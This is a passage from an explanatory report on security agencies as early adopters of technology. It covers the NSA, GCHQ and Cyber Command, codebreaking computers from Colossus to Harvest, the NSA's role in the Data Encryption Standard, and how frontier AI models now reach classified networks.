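# Security agencies as early adopters of frontier AI and the precedents they set

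## Which agencies, which models, and what counts as a precedent

Security agencies are a state's intelligence services and defence bodies, which intercept communications, run spies, study satellite pictures, guard secret networks and fight wars. Since the Second World War they have often bought or built new information technology before civilian government, and the terms they settled on have sometimes become the terms for everyone else. The newest such technology is the frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

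### The agencies

The National Security Agency (NSA) plays the largest part in this history. It is part of the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, called the Department of War in government documents since September 2025). The NSA intercepts foreign communications, which is known as signals intelligence, and protects the most sensitive American systems from interception by others. Its protective work includes producing the codes that secure the country's weapons, according to the NSA's *Mission & Combat Support*.

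The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) also collects foreign intelligence. Its *Our Mission* lists two further functions: "all-source analysis", which combines intercepts, pictures, agents' reports and public material into a judgement, and covert action on the president's orders. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency is responsible for pictures and maps. Its deputy director told a House subcommittee that it had over 15,000 specialists at more than 200 sites in 20 countries (Markham, 2026, *Testimony of Mr. Brett Markham*).

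US Cyber Command, which the Pentagon set up in 2010, is a military command, not an intelligence service. It defends the Pentagon's networks, counters foreign hackers who threaten the United States, and carries out cyber operations for other commanders. It ran more than 8,000 missions in 2025, according to Nextgov's *Cyber Command carried out over 8,000 missions in 2025, director says* (2026). One officer heads both Cyber Command and the NSA, an arrangement called the "dual hat". The current head is General Joshua Rudd, whom the Senate confirmed in March 2026 (DefenseScoop, 2026).

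The Director of National Intelligence supervises the intelligence services, advises the president, sets common priorities and oversees the national intelligence budget, but does not command the Pentagon's forces. The NSA director therefore answers to the Director of National Intelligence for interception work and to the Secretary of Defense for military work.

GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA, does the same two jobs. Its protective arm, the National Cyber Security Centre, has advised government, businesses and citizens since 2016. *Pioneering a New National Security*, GCHQ's 2021 paper on AI, explains that British law requires both a minister and an independent judicial commissioner to approve an interception warrant.

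### The NSA's double mission

Suppose NSA staff find a flaw in a widely used operating system. If they tell the manufacturer, it issues a patch that fixes the flaw on computers at American hospitals and the Pentagon, but also at foreign ministries whose communications the NSA wants to read. If they keep quiet, the NSA can keep using the flaw to read those communications, but anyone else who finds it can exploit it too.

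The President's Review Group, a five-member panel that President Obama appointed after Edward Snowden's leaks, explained in December 2013 why this conflict had sharpened. When armed forces used their own equipment, commanders could secretly order their people to repair a weakness and go on exploiting it in the enemy's systems. Once soldiers, civilians and adversaries all used the same commercial products, nobody could repair their own side's systems without alerting adversaries. The panel also observed that a successful break-in gives the director new intelligence, while a year of steady defence produces nothing that anyone notices. It recommended that the NSA's defensive directorate become a separate agency and that the NSA and Cyber Command have different heads.

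There is a serious case for keeping offense and defense in one agency. The panel granted that experts learn by both attacking and defending systems, but thought they could keep sharing what they learned across two agencies. CyberScoop's *NSA seeks to reassure on merging cyber defense, offense* quotes Chris Inglis, a former NSA deputy director, on the "clear synergies". It also includes a less favorable account from inside the agency, which described the two staffs as "almost like two different tribes".

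The government did the opposite of what the panel advised. Before the panel's report was final, officials announced that one general would continue to lead both organisations, according to emptywheel's *NSA Reorganizing in Manner that Directly Conflicts with President's Review Group Recommendation* (2016). In 2016 the NSA merged its offensive and defensive directorates into a new operations directorate. MeriTalk's *The Situation Report* put the number of defensive staff who moved at about 3,000. The NSA now has a cybersecurity directorate again, but it is still part of the agency.

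Under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, several agencies decide together whether to tell a manufacturer about an individual flaw. The NSA's defensive directorate originally housed the process's secretariat, according to the privacy organisation EPIC, and the Review Group wanted the White House's National Security Council to take over. EPIC's *White House Vulnerability Review Charter Provides Process for Disclosing Tech Flaws* (2017) noted that a 2017 charter gave seats to the departments of Commerce and Homeland Security, among others, but left the NSA as secretariat. That same year, the WannaCry attack showed the danger of keeping a flaw secret. It used a leaked NSA tool called EternalBlue to disable computers around the world, as Dark Reading pointed out.

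GCHQ has its own "Equity Process". Ian Levy, then technical director of the National Cyber Security Centre, insisted in ITPro's *GCHQ opens up about concealing cyber threats from global community* that disclosure is the default. GCHQ's own Equity Board is one of the bodies that must approve a decision, so outsiders have to take much of this on trust.

The dual hat also forces a choice between spying on a target and attacking it, because once Cyber Command disables a foreign network, the NSA can no longer learn anything from it. In *Advance Policy Questions for Lieutenant General Joshua M. Rudd, USA*, Rudd told senators that a single leader accountable for both results should make that choice. The Review Group had disagreed because military doctrine does not normally put intelligence in control of combat. Neither position settles who represents the interests of the hospital with the unpatched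 computer. That question matters for AI because a model that finds software flaws is equally useful to attackers and defenders, and because Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has the NSA director decide which models have crossed a threshold of hacking ability.

### What a frontier model does for an agency

A frontier model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text, code and images and will attempt almost any task a user describes in ordinary language. That generality is recent. In its 2021 paper, GCHQ still described AI systems as fit only for "very limited, tightly-defined problems", with a separate system for each.

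Agencies want such models mainly for analysis, translation and cyber operations. In analysis, a model can sort, summarise and connect more reports than any staff could read. GCHQ said it wanted software that picks out material for analysts and leaves the decision to them. Older, narrower tools already do some of this work. Markham said that automated tools, which detect changes and extract features in imagery, do about 30 percent of the basic analytic work at his agency. In translation, a model can turn a foreign intercept into rough English, so that scarce linguists can spend their time on the passages that matter. In cyber operations, it can look for flaws in software, write code to exploit or repair them, and spot an intruder's traces in network records. *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd* (2026) describes a growing series of AI pilot projects at Cyber Command, many of which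 already affect operations.

News that an agency "has access" to a model can mean different things. Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* distinguishes use through a service the company controls, a copy running inside a government environment, and access for testing the security of classified networks. A company can switch off a service it controls, but it has far less control over a copy on government machines.

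### Secret networks and contract figures

The United States classifies information as confidential, secret or top secret, according to the damage that disclosure would do. Britain's levels are official, secret and top secret. Someone with a clearance must also need the information for their job before they can see it. Information from the most sensitive sources is further divided into compartments, each with its own list of approved readers.

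Computer networks are divided the same way. Secret and top-secret data each have their own networks, which the agencies keep apart from the public internet, so an analyst on one of them cannot simply open a chatbot's website. Someone has to install the model on hardware cleared for that level, and an official has to accept the security risk in writing before anyone uses it. This last step, called accreditation, can take longer than the purchase and often has to be repeated at the next level up.

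The contract figure in a headline is usually the ceiling, the most the government may spend over the life of the agreement. The obligation, the amount it has legally committed, may be a small fraction of that, and the amount it has paid may be smaller still. Because an agreement with a $200 million ceiling can begin with a $2 million obligation and end there, only obligations and payments show how much the government bought.

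### Why agencies come early, and why they come late

The most obvious reason agencies adopt technology early is money. The Review Group described US intelligence as operating on a scale of tens of billions of dollars. Agencies also have problems that no commercial customer shares. Colossus, the electronic machine delivered to the British codebreakers at Bletchley Park in January 1944, was built because German military messages were arriving faster than older machinery could process them. An agency can accept many failed experiments if one success lets it read an enemy's communications. Secrecy also helps, because ministers don't lose their jobs over failures that nobody hears about.

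These advantages count for less when the technology comes from a mass market. In 2021, GCHQ contrasted Colossus, a secret project, with modern AI development, which is open and runs through the whole economy. Agencies that once commissioned their own machines now often wait for commercial products to pass accreditation. OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to the public in July 2026, and by Defense One's account federal customers got them through an authorised service in August, a short delay by government standards.

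Old equipment also slows adoption. The senators who questioned Rudd noted that parts of the armed forces had been using encryption systems the NSA considered obsolete and vulnerable, and that Pentagon officials refused in fiscal year 2022 to keep issuing the waivers that allowed this. Caution slows adoption too, sometimes for good reason. Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said in August 2026 that people would "double-, triple-check" the models' output for compliance with the law. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) suggests that the White House has nonetheless lost patience with the pace. An agency that is among the first to try an unreleased model in a small experiment can therefore still be among the last to give all its analysts an ordinary one.

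### What makes a precedent

In this report, a precedent is an arrangement that later actors copy, cite or have to obey. An arrangement that nobody follows does not count, even if it was the first of its kind or striking at the time.

An arrangement usually becomes a precedent through a contract, an institution, a technical standard or custom. A contract sets a precedent when later contracts reuse its wording. For example, an "any lawful use" clause lets the government use a model for anything the law permits, whatever the developer's usage policy says, and it becomes a precedent once officials can show it to the next supplier as the normal term. An institution can continue an arrangement after the people who made it have left. The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and the government's testing of frontier models continued under the new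 name. A technical standard can reach people who never dealt with the agency, as the Data Encryption Standard of 1977 reached banks and their customers. Custom is the least formal of the four. In the early 1980s some American cryptographers sent the NSA their papers before publication, though no law required them to.

How an arrangement ends depends partly on whether it rests on a contract, an executive order or a technical standard. A contract ends when it expires or one side terminates it, and a president can quickly revoke an executive order. A standard built into millions of machines may stay in use after officials withdraw it.

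Any case then raises three questions: what was new, what carried it forward, and what reversed or limited it. Under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, an agency that found a flaw no longer decided alone whether to keep it secret, which was new. The board and its secretariat carried the practice into the 2017 charter. The process is limited because its deliberations are secret and the NSA, an interested party, runs the secretariat. Britain may have copied it, since GCHQ's process has a similar purpose and nearly the same name, but two agencies with the same dilemma could also have arrived at the same remedy independently. Resemblance alone does not establish a precedent, and shared wording, an explicit citation or a legal duty is much better evidence.

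### How far the evidence can be trusted

Declassified histories are usually good sources for machines, dates and names, because insiders wrote them from the files. But censors then removed material they wanted to protect, and outsiders cannot tell whether a missing page was withheld to protect a source or to hide a mistake. For example, a government paper on the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, published by the digital rights group EFF (2015), contains whole sentences about flaws in NSA-approved equipment next to list items that are redacted except for their letters.

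Contracts reliably record what the parties promised, but they are weak evidence of what anyone did afterwards. Court filings are better evidence of conduct because witnesses swear to them and the opposing side has a strong incentive to find errors. Each side still selects its facts, however, and the government may file the most important ones under seal.

An official order proves only that someone gave an instruction. The executive order of June 2026 allowed 60 days for a classified benchmarking process and a voluntary scheme for pre-release access to models. Defense One noted in August that Kosiba's remarks did not establish that the scheme was fully operational. Official testimony can provide figures that no one else has, but they tend to make the programs look good. Markham told Congress that Maven, his agency's AI program for finding objects in imagery, had cut detection time "by as much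 as 80 percent in some cases". The figure came from the military commands that use the system, and he gave neither the typical reduction nor the original detection time.

Much of what is known about current use comes from leaks and anonymous officials. They can reveal what an agency would never announce, but they can also serve the leaker's side in a dispute over budgets or policy. The Defense One article on Kosiba contains all the grades of evidence. He said on the record that the NSA wants "access to all the models", but declined to identify the companies or say which models the agency uses. Current and former officials told the New York Times that the NSA was trying out Anthropic's Mythos model on American military networks and against the networks of rival states. It is established that the NSA wants this access, but the Mythos trial is credible reporting that no public document yet confirms.

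Some facts are unavailable even to the companies concerned. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, complained that the NSA will label models by "a classified benchmark you can't see or contest" (Breaking Defense, 2026). The order does allow officials to share assessments with developers "as appropriate", but the officials decide when that is.

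## Codebreakers as the first customers for computers, 1943–1962

Codebreaking agencies paid for some of the first electronic computers because they needed machines that no company sold. Over two decades, development contracts became routine. The agency set a requirement far beyond what existing equipment could do, paid a supplier to meet it and took the first machine. The supplier then sold a version to other customers. Secrecy ruled out such sales for Britain's Colossus.

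### Colossus

German army headquarters exchanged their most important messages by teleprinter, encrypted with a machine made by the Lorenz company. The machine combined the text with seemingly random characters generated by its wheels. To read a message, the codebreakers at Bletchley Park had to work out where each wheel had started. William Tutte, a mathematician there, found that testing the correct starting positions on a message gave a result with a slight statistical bias. A machine could therefore try one position after another, count how often a telltale pattern occurred, and pick out the positions with unusually high counts.

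The first such machine, Heath Robinson, compared two loops of paper tape, one with the message and one with the wheel patterns. It often broke down, and its operators struggled to keep the tapes synchronized. Tommy Flowers, an engineer at the Post Office's research station, wanted to generate the wheel patterns with vacuum tubes, which would leave only one tape to read. The managers thought tubes were too unreliable, but Flowers had used them in telephone equipment and knew they lasted if left on. *Cryptology's Role in the Early Development of Computer Capabilities* (Boone and Hearn, 2015) reports that the managers carried on with Heath Robinson and let Flowers decide whether to build his own machine.

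Flowers delivered Colossus by truck on 18 January 1944, according to The Record's *GCHQ celebrates 80th anniversary of world's first digital computer*. The machine read 5,000 characters a second, and Boone and Hearn credit it with cutting the time to process a message from weeks to hours. Colossus found wheel settings but did not print German text, so a separate team finished the decryption. Ten were running by the end of the war, and the later ones had about 2,400 tubes each.

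The British then destroyed eight of the ten Colossus machines to keep them secret, and in the 1960s they destroyed the other two along with the documentation. The government admitted what Colossus had been only in the 1970s, after the computer scientist Brian Randell found a reference to it by chance. Meanwhile the credit for the first electronic computer went to ENIAC, which the University of Pennsylvania built for the US Army and showed to the public in February 1946. That summer the university taught a course on computer design. One of the people it influenced was the British engineer Maurice Wilkes, who modelled Cambridge University's EDSAC on ENIAC's American successor while comparable British electronics remained a state secret.

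Despite the secrecy, people with clearances still used what they had seen. Two US Navy mathematicians, Howard Campaigne and James Pendergrass, had served at Bletchley Park and knew Colossus, and in 1946 they persuaded the Navy to acquire a programmable computer. Secrecy also kept Colossus off the market, but it is unclear how much Britain lost commercially. The machine did one kind of job and could not store a program, so its natural peacetime customers were other codebreakers, and the market for it may have been small.

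### Engineering Research Associates and Atlas

In 1945, the US Navy was about to lose the engineers behind its wartime codebreaking machines. Their laboratory, at the National Cash Register plant in Dayton, Ohio, had produced about 1,200 machines of some 140 types. The engineers turned down civil service posts, and National Cash Register wanted to return to office equipment. Samuel Snyder (1977), who had worked on the agency's computers, wrote in *Influence of U.S. Cryptologic Organizations on the Digital Computer Industry* that several firms refused such work because they would need cleared staff and guarded premises, and saw no profit in machines with such limited uses.

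Several naval officers proposed to start a company. Kenneth Flamm (1988), in the chapter *Military Roots* of *Creating the Computer*, found that seventeen companies declined to invest before John Parker agreed. Parker had Navy connections and was associated with a glider manufacturer in St. Paul, Minnesota, where Engineering Research Associates (ERA) opened in January 1946. ERA did not yet qualify for large government contracts, so the Navy bent its rules and gave work without competition to ERA and its established sister company. Although ERA was private, in its first years it was very nearly a branch of the Navy. Forty of its 51 founding technical staff came from the Navy's codebreaking unit in Washington, and naval personnel supervised the work on site.

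The main contract paid ERA's costs plus a fixed fee, so the Navy carried the risk of overruns. It also let the Navy assign numbered tasks at short notice. The early tasks were for machines that each attacked a particular problem. Pendergrass saw that such machines were expensive and that sometimes the problem had disappeared by the time the machine was ready. After attending the Pennsylvania course, he argued for a single computer that could be reprogrammed for each new problem. In 1947 the Navy ordered one, called Atlas, as Task 13.

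ERA took much of Atlas's design from two more open projects, John von Neumann's computer at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and the Whirlwind at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). ERA's own specialty was the magnetic drum, a spinning cylinder that stored data on its surface. A program had to wait an average of 8,500 microseconds for the right spot to come around, though careful placement of the data could cut this to 32. *History of NSA General-Purpose Electronic Digital Computers* (Snyder, 1964) puts the cost of Atlas at about $950,000. ERA delivered the machine, which had about 2,700 tubes, on 8 December 1950, and it was usually available more than 90 percent of the time. It had no magnetic tape, so it could not handle jobs with very large volumes of data. According to a declassified NSA history, codebreakers used it on Venona, the wartime messages of Soviet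 spies.

A year after delivering Atlas, ERA received permission to sell it commercially. It named the product the ERA 1101, after the binary form of 13, and offered it with no documentation, no operating system and little more than paper tape for input and output. ERA built only one, for its own office. Its successor, Atlas II, which the codebreakers received in October 1953, became the ERA 1103, and the company made twenty.

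Two later contracts disappointed the agency but led to commercial computers. In the mid-1950s the NSA, which had absorbed the Army and Navy codebreakers, was receiving 37 tons of intercepts a month. It hired Raytheon to build a giant sorting machine called Nomad, then cancelled the contract in 1954 after spending about $3.25 million. Snyder partly blamed his own agency, which had signed the contract before settling the design and had too few engineers to supervise the work. Yet he traced the Datamatic 1000, the first Honeywell computer, directly to Nomad. Solo, a transistor computer from Philco, cost $1,007,700 and needed about a year of repairs after it arrived in 1958. The NSA had wanted forty but bought only one, and Philco sold a version as the Transac S-1000.

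### Harvest and Project Lightning

In 1955 IBM offered the NSA the first machine from its Stretch research programme for a fixed $3.5 million. IBM had spent millions on the research and said it could not afford to build the computer. The agency's engineers thought the price was a bargain but turned the offer down because the fast memory was unproven and the design did not suit codebreaking. Instead, the NSA paid IBM nearly $2 million for three studies, on memory, system design and magnetic tape. Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory, accepted substantially the same offer.

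IBM now had to satisfy three kinds of customer. The laboratory wanted fast arithmetic on very large numbers, the NSA wanted to perform simple logical operations on huge volumes of text, and businesses wanted economy and reliability. IBM designed a common central processor with a different attachment for each government customer. The NSA's attachment drew two streams of characters from memory, compared or combined them, and sent a single stream of results back. This suited codebreakers looking for passages that two intercepted messages had in common. The complete system was called Harvest.

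NSA staff estimated in 1957 that Harvest would sort data 50 to 100 times faster than the IBM 705, a large business computer of the time. Harvest was delivered in early 1962, about 15 months late and 32 percent over the original cost estimate. Its fastest memory took 0.9 microseconds to reach an item instead of the planned 0.5. The tape system, which fetched cartridges automatically, met all its goals.

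Harvest ran until 1976, and the agency's own historians disagree about how good it was. Snyder wrote that it "functioned very well throughout" and did jobs inconceivable on any other computer. The declassified NSA history calls it very difficult to use and slower than planned, and mentions that Snyder had opposed the project. Both accounts may be right, since a machine can be hard to use and still be the only one that can do the work. IBM never planned a commercial model. Snyder claimed that Harvest influenced the System/360, IBM's commercial success of the 1960s, but this claim rests on shared engineers and ideas, which are harder to trace than a product.

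Snyder heard that Project Lightning began at a cocktail party in July 1956. The NSA's director, General Ralph Canine, was tired of hearing that machines could never keep up with analysts' needs. "Build me a thousand megacycle machine!" he said. "I'll get the money!" He got $25 million for five years, with President Eisenhower's backing. The NSA was under pressure to break Soviet ciphers, and a study under former President Hoover had recommended an effort on the scale of the atomic bomb project.

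Lightning funded research into circuits rather than one finished computer. Eight main contractors looked for ways to make codebreaking equipment a thousand times faster, and much of their work was public. They produced more than 160 journal articles and 320 patent applications. In 1964 Snyder thought that Lightning had "undoubtedly" done more than any other NSA effort to shape new computers. By 1977 he had conceded that most later commercial machines relied mainly on transistors and integrated circuits instead, which were easier to manufacture in quantity.

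### Did codebreakers build the computer industry?

The case for the codebreakers as early customers is strongest for the years before 1953. Flamm cites an estimate that ERA produced 80 percent, by value, of the computers sold in the United States through 1952. He also put federal spending on computer research and development at $15 million to $20 million a year by 1950, with ERA and Whirlwind together receiving between a third and a half. Jay Forrester, who ran Whirlwind, estimated that ERA was three times the size of his own project. By these figures, ERA alone received between a quarter and three-eighths of the money. But Forrester had his own large budget to defend, and ERA also worked for sponsors other than the codebreakers.

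The number of machines built tells a different story. The figures below come from Flamm and Snyder.

| Machine | Origin | Number built |
|---|---|---|
| ERA 1101 | Navy codebreakers' Atlas | 1 |
| ERA 1103 | Navy codebreakers' Atlas II | 20 |
| Harvest | NSA contract | 1 |
| UNIVAC | Census Bureau order | 46 |
| IBM 701 | IBM's own money, in expectation of Korean War orders | 19 |
| IBM 650 | IBM's small business machine | More than 1,000 |
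| IBM 1401 | IBM's low-cost machine | More than 12,000 |

Other government buyers also contributed more than the codebreakers to the computer technology that lasted. The Army paid almost $800,000 for ENIAC, and the lectures and reports that followed taught a generation of designers. The Army, the Navy and later the Atomic Energy Commission financed von Neumann's computer, and laboratories from Los Alamos to Moscow copied its published plans. The IBM 701, which IBM used to demonstrate machine translation in 1954, followed its logical design. Whirlwind began as a flight simulator for the Navy and survived because the Air Force wanted a defence against Soviet bombers. The project produced magnetic-core memory, the standard fast memory from the mid-1950s to the early 1970s. Even the codebreakers had their first success with an electronic computer, in July 1950, on a machine at a civilian agency,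 the National Bureau of Standards. Snyder's *Earliest Applications of the Computer at NSA* describes how they used this machine, SEAC. The Air Force had funded it as a stopgap, and it cost about $188,000, a fifth of the price of Atlas.

Businesses became the main source of demand for computers during the 1950s, although the government still reduced manufacturers' risk. IBM decided to produce the 650 partly because its Washington office promised to sell fifty to federal users. The 650 also has the best-documented link between codebreaking and the mass market. Its memory was a magnetic drum, and IBM had obtained rights to ERA's drum patents after a joint design project that began in 1949. People also brought knowledge from codebreaking into the computer industry. Ralph Palmer, who led IBM's move into electronics, had spent the war at the Navy's laboratory in Dayton, and William Norris of ERA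 went on to head Control Data, a major computer maker.

The historian Colin Burke, who wrote NSA's *It Wasn't All Magic*, is more sceptical about the war years. He argues that constant emergencies kept American codebreakers from inventing the general-purpose computer, because they always needed a machine for the cipher they were attacking. Flamm suspects that the codebreakers helped ENIAC by accident. When the Navy took over the Dayton laboratory in late 1942, the Army lost the team that was designing its calculator. A few months later, the Army accepted the ENIAC proposal from Pennsylvania, which it had previously ignored. Flamm infers the connection from the dates, and no document confirms it.

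Snyder wrote that the industry might have come years later without money from the US government, and his examples include the Army and the Census Bureau. That is a more modest claim than the one sometimes made for his agency, and the evidence supports it. Codebreakers kept one important company in business when private investors would not, and they paid for components that others used. Without them the United States would still have had UNIVAC, Whirlwind and probably IBM's computers, though the 650 might have taken a different form.

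### Frontier models and the order of payment

Development contracts became less important once companies could pay for their own research. From the mid-1960s the NSA bought commercial computers and also commissioned its own, and its programmers wrote special software for them. By 1968 it had more than 100 machines.

Agencies now approach frontier models in much the same way, but with even less influence over the initial design. Investors and commercial customers pay for a model's development, the company puts it on sale, and a security agency then pays to adapt it for classified networks. The agency therefore needs the developer's consent, whereas ERA had to wait for permission before it could sell the 1101 to anyone else, and the NSA could make IBM redesign a computer around its problems. By the time an agency arrives, a frontier developer already has millions of other users and has written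 its usage policy without the agency.

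## The Data Encryption Standard and secret advice on public standards

Codebreakers influenced computers in the 1940s and 1950s by paying for them, but in the 1970s the NSA spent much less to influence civilian encryption, used by banks and government offices, by giving advice. The result was the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a published cipher that the US government adopted in 1977. *The Data Encryption Standard*, by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (1987), gives an estimate that DES had cost the NSA about $460,000 by then, and IBM, which designed it, $6 million to $10 million. The NSA did not explain its advice, so outsiders could only guess whether it had made the cipher stronger or weaker until they learned decades later that it had done both.

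### From Lucifer to a federal standard

A cipher scrambles a message using fixed rules and a secret number called the key. The rules of DES are public, so its security depends on keeping the key secret. The key is a string of 56 bits (zeros and ones).

The National Bureau of Standards, a civilian agency that later became NIST, set standards for government computers. In 1972 it decided that federal offices needed a common cipher for their unclassified data and turned to the NSA because hardly anyone else in the country had the expertise. The Bureau's public call for ciphers in May 1973 brought few replies, none of them suitable. The NSA then began work on its own cipher, according to its partly declassified internal history of the Cold War, but stopped when one of its managers discovered that IBM was adapting an earlier cipher called Lucifer.

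Horst Feistel had designed Lucifer at IBM, and its first customer was Lloyds Bank, which asked in 1971 about protecting the messages to its cash dispensers. Without encryption, a thief could record the message that authorised a withdrawal and replay it until the machine was empty. The NSA gave Walter Tuchman, who led IBM's team, a security clearance and worked with him on the new version. The bureau repeated its call in August 1974, IBM submitted the cipher, and in October the NSA reported that the cipher it had helped to design was acceptable.

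When the bureau published the cipher for comment in March 1975, two changes worried cryptographers outside the government. The key had shrunk from Lucifer's 128 bits to 56, and IBM had altered a set of tables called S-boxes without saying how it had chosen the new ones. Some critics suspected a "trapdoor", a hidden weakness that only the NSA could use. The bureau held a workshop on the cipher's mathematics in September 1976, according to the proceedings by Branstad, Gait and Katzke. Participants complained that they could not assess the design without IBM's criteria. IBM replied that the NSA had asked it not to discuss what the agency's tests had revealed. The Commerce Department approved the standard in November, and the bureau published it in January 1977 without changing the algorithm.

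The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978) largely cleared the NSA. The committee's staff found that the agency had "convinced IBM that a reduced key size was sufficient" and had indirectly helped with the S-boxes, but had not tampered with the design. Most of the scientists they consulted thought DES would be secure enough for at least five to ten years. The staff also rejected claims that the NSA had harassed academic cryptographers. But the full study was classified, so the public had to take the committee's findings on trust.

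### What the S-boxes do

DES encrypts 64 bits at a time. It splits them into two halves and repeats the same procedure for sixteen rounds. Each round expands one half from 32 bits to 48 by using some bits twice, then combines them with 48 bits of the key using exclusive-or (XOR), which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. The result goes in groups of six bits to the eight S-boxes, lookup tables that each replace six bits with four. The cipher shuffles the resulting 32 bits and XORs them into the other half, and the two halves swap roles for the next round.

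Everything in DES apart from the S-boxes, which are lookup tables, is linear: each output bit is the XOR of certain input bits. If the S-boxes were linear too, anyone with a message and its encrypted version could write the whole cipher as simultaneous equations and solve them for the key. The security of DES therefore depends mostly on the S-boxes, and a designer who wanted to hide a weakness would probably put it there.

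One way to attack such tables is differential cryptanalysis. An attacker who tries to follow a single message through DES soon gets lost, because unknown key bits enter the calculation before every table. Differential cryptanalysis follows two messages at once. The attacker picks two that differ in known positions and has both encrypted under the same key. If the corresponding parts of the two messages are *a* and *b*, and the key bits are *k*, the inputs to a table are *a* ⊕ *k* and *b* ⊕ *k*, where ⊕ stands for XOR. The difference between them is

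(*a* ⊕ *k*) ⊕ (*b* ⊕ *k*) = *a* ⊕ *b*

and the key has dropped out. The attacker knows how the two inputs differ without knowing either one.

The difference between the outputs is less certain, but some differences are more likely than others. Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, shows that if two inputs to the first S-box differ by 110100, only eight of the sixteen possible output differences ever occur, and one of them occurs for eight of the 32 possible pairs. An attacker who guesses that difference is right a quarter of the time. The attacker chains such guesses through successive rounds and keeps encrypting pairs until one behaves as predicted, then uses that pair to work out some bits of the key.

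Eli Biham and Adi Shamir began working on this method in 1988 and published a series of papers on it from 1991. It worked surprisingly badly against DES. The most promising chain involves three neighbouring S-boxes in every second round, and all three bets succeed together with probability 35/8192, or about one in 234. Because the chain has to hold for six of these rounds, Biham and Shamir estimated that an attacker would need about 234^6, or 1.6 × 10^14, chosen messages. The machine that holds the secret key has to encrypt them all, which would take five years even at a million messages a second.

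Don Coppersmith, who helped design the S-boxes, explained in 1994 why differential cryptanalysis fared so badly against DES. IBM's team knew about the technique by 1974, called it the "T attack", and wrote several design rules to defeat it. Under one rule, no more than eight of the 32 input pairs with a given difference could produce the same output difference, so an attacker predicting that output difference would be right at most a quarter of the time. Another rule made the attack's chain through three neighbouring S-boxes as unlikely as possible. IBM kept the rules secret after discussions with the NSA, because anyone who read them could have worked out the attack and used it on other countries' ciphers.

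Coppersmith had an interest in defending his own work, but readers can check his main point themselves, because the tables have been public since 1975 and anyone can test them against his rules. Outsiders had worked out several of the rules from the tables alone. It is harder to say who deserves the credit. Coppersmith describes the NSA's contribution as technical advice, while an NSA official, Richard "Dickie" George, said in 2011 that "we had to change the S-boxes".

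The secret experts also missed, or at least did not fully guard against, linear cryptanalysis, which Mitsuru Matsui developed in the early 1990s. It exploits places where the tables are close to linear. It needs about a tenth as much text as the differential attack, and the attacker doesn't have to choose the text. Coppersmith recalled a rule that gave some protection, but it was weaker than the one he would have recommended in hindsight.

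### The 56-bit key

Even the strongest tables cannot protect a cipher from an attacker who can try every key. A 56-bit key has 2^56 possible values, or about 7.2 × 10^16, and each extra bit doubles that number. A machine that tests 90 billion keys a second would try them all in a little over nine days and, on average, find the right one in half that time.

The NSA's internal history describes how the agency settled on this length. Its codebreakers feared that a good public cipher would spread to foreign governments, drug traffickers and terrorists. Others at the agency had just learned how much the Soviet Union was picking up from American telephone calls, and thought protecting the country's own communications mattered more. After they won the argument, the agency considered whether a standard could resist every attack except trying all the keys, yet still be weak enough for an attacker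 with very expensive equipment to break that way. The agency worked with IBM to strengthen the S-boxes. It also tried to persuade IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56.

This is the most important document in the case because the Senate summary left out both the 48-bit key and the reason for wanting it. When the NSA released the same history in 2007, it blacked out the passage about the key. The table shows how much the key length mattered against a machine that tests 90 billion keys a second.

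| Key length | Who wanted it | Time to try every key |
|---|---|---|
| 48 bits | NSA | 52 minutes |
| 56 bits | The compromise in DES | 9.3 days |
| 64 bits | IBM, before the compromise | 6.5 years |
| 128 bits | IBM, in Lucifer | About 10^20 years |

No such machine existed in the 1970s, but Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University argued that one could be built. Diffie (1998), in *Foreword by Whitfield Diffie to Cracking DES*, recalled that he first estimated $650 million for a machine that would find a key in a week. By June 1977, when he and Hellman published their critique, the estimate was $20 million for a machine that would take a day. They proposed a million chips working in parallel, each testing a million keys a second. At a workshop in August 1976, the standards bureau had calculated that its existing computers would need 17,000 years. Both estimates could be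 correct, since the bureau's was for general-purpose computers rather than a machine built only to find keys.

In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, built a machine to crack DES keys. EFF's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) About the Electronic Frontier Foundation's "DES Cracker" Machine* (1998) puts the budget at about $210,000, of which $80,000 went on design and testing and the rest on materials. An ordinary personal computer controlled the machine's roughly 1,500 custom chips. On 13 July it started on a message that the company RSA had encrypted for a public contest. It found the key 56 hours later, after searching 24.8 percent of the possible keys at an average of 88.8 billion a second. According to EFF's *Cracking DES*, in January 1999 the machine worked with nearly 100,000 ordinary computers on the internet to break another message in 22 hours and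 15 minutes.

The EFF machine had about a tenth of the speed of the one Diffie and Hellman had proposed, at about one percent of the price. It came 21 years after their paper, so it doesn't prove that their machine would have worked in 1977, but it did discredit officials' more recent claims. In June 1997 the NSA's deputy director, William Crowell, told a House committee that a $3 million Cray computer would need 7,000 years to break one message with a 64-bit key. By the arithmetic above, EFF's machine could have done the same job in at most six and a half years, at less than a tenth of the cost.

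The Senate committee's scientists had said DES would be secure for five to ten years, and on the public evidence they were right, but people kept using it for longer than that. The NSA proposed a stronger replacement in 1987, but the banks had already invested heavily in DES equipment and asked to keep the standard unchanged. By the end of 1997, 281 foreign and 466 American products used DES. Many users moved to Triple DES, which applies the cipher three times with different keys, and in 2001 NIST adopted a successor, the Advanced Encryption Standard. NIST chose this standard through an open competition, in which cryptographers from around the world attacked one another's designs in public, and two Belgians designed the winner.

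### Dual_EC_DRBG

Soon after that competition, the NSA was advising NIST on another standard. Encryption software needs random numbers, especially to make keys. A computer collects a small amount of true randomness, for instance from the timing of internal events, and a pseudorandom number generator stretches it into a long series of numbers. The generator keeps a secret number, called its state, and uses it to calculate each output and then the next state. Anyone who learns the state can predict every later output, including those used to make keys.

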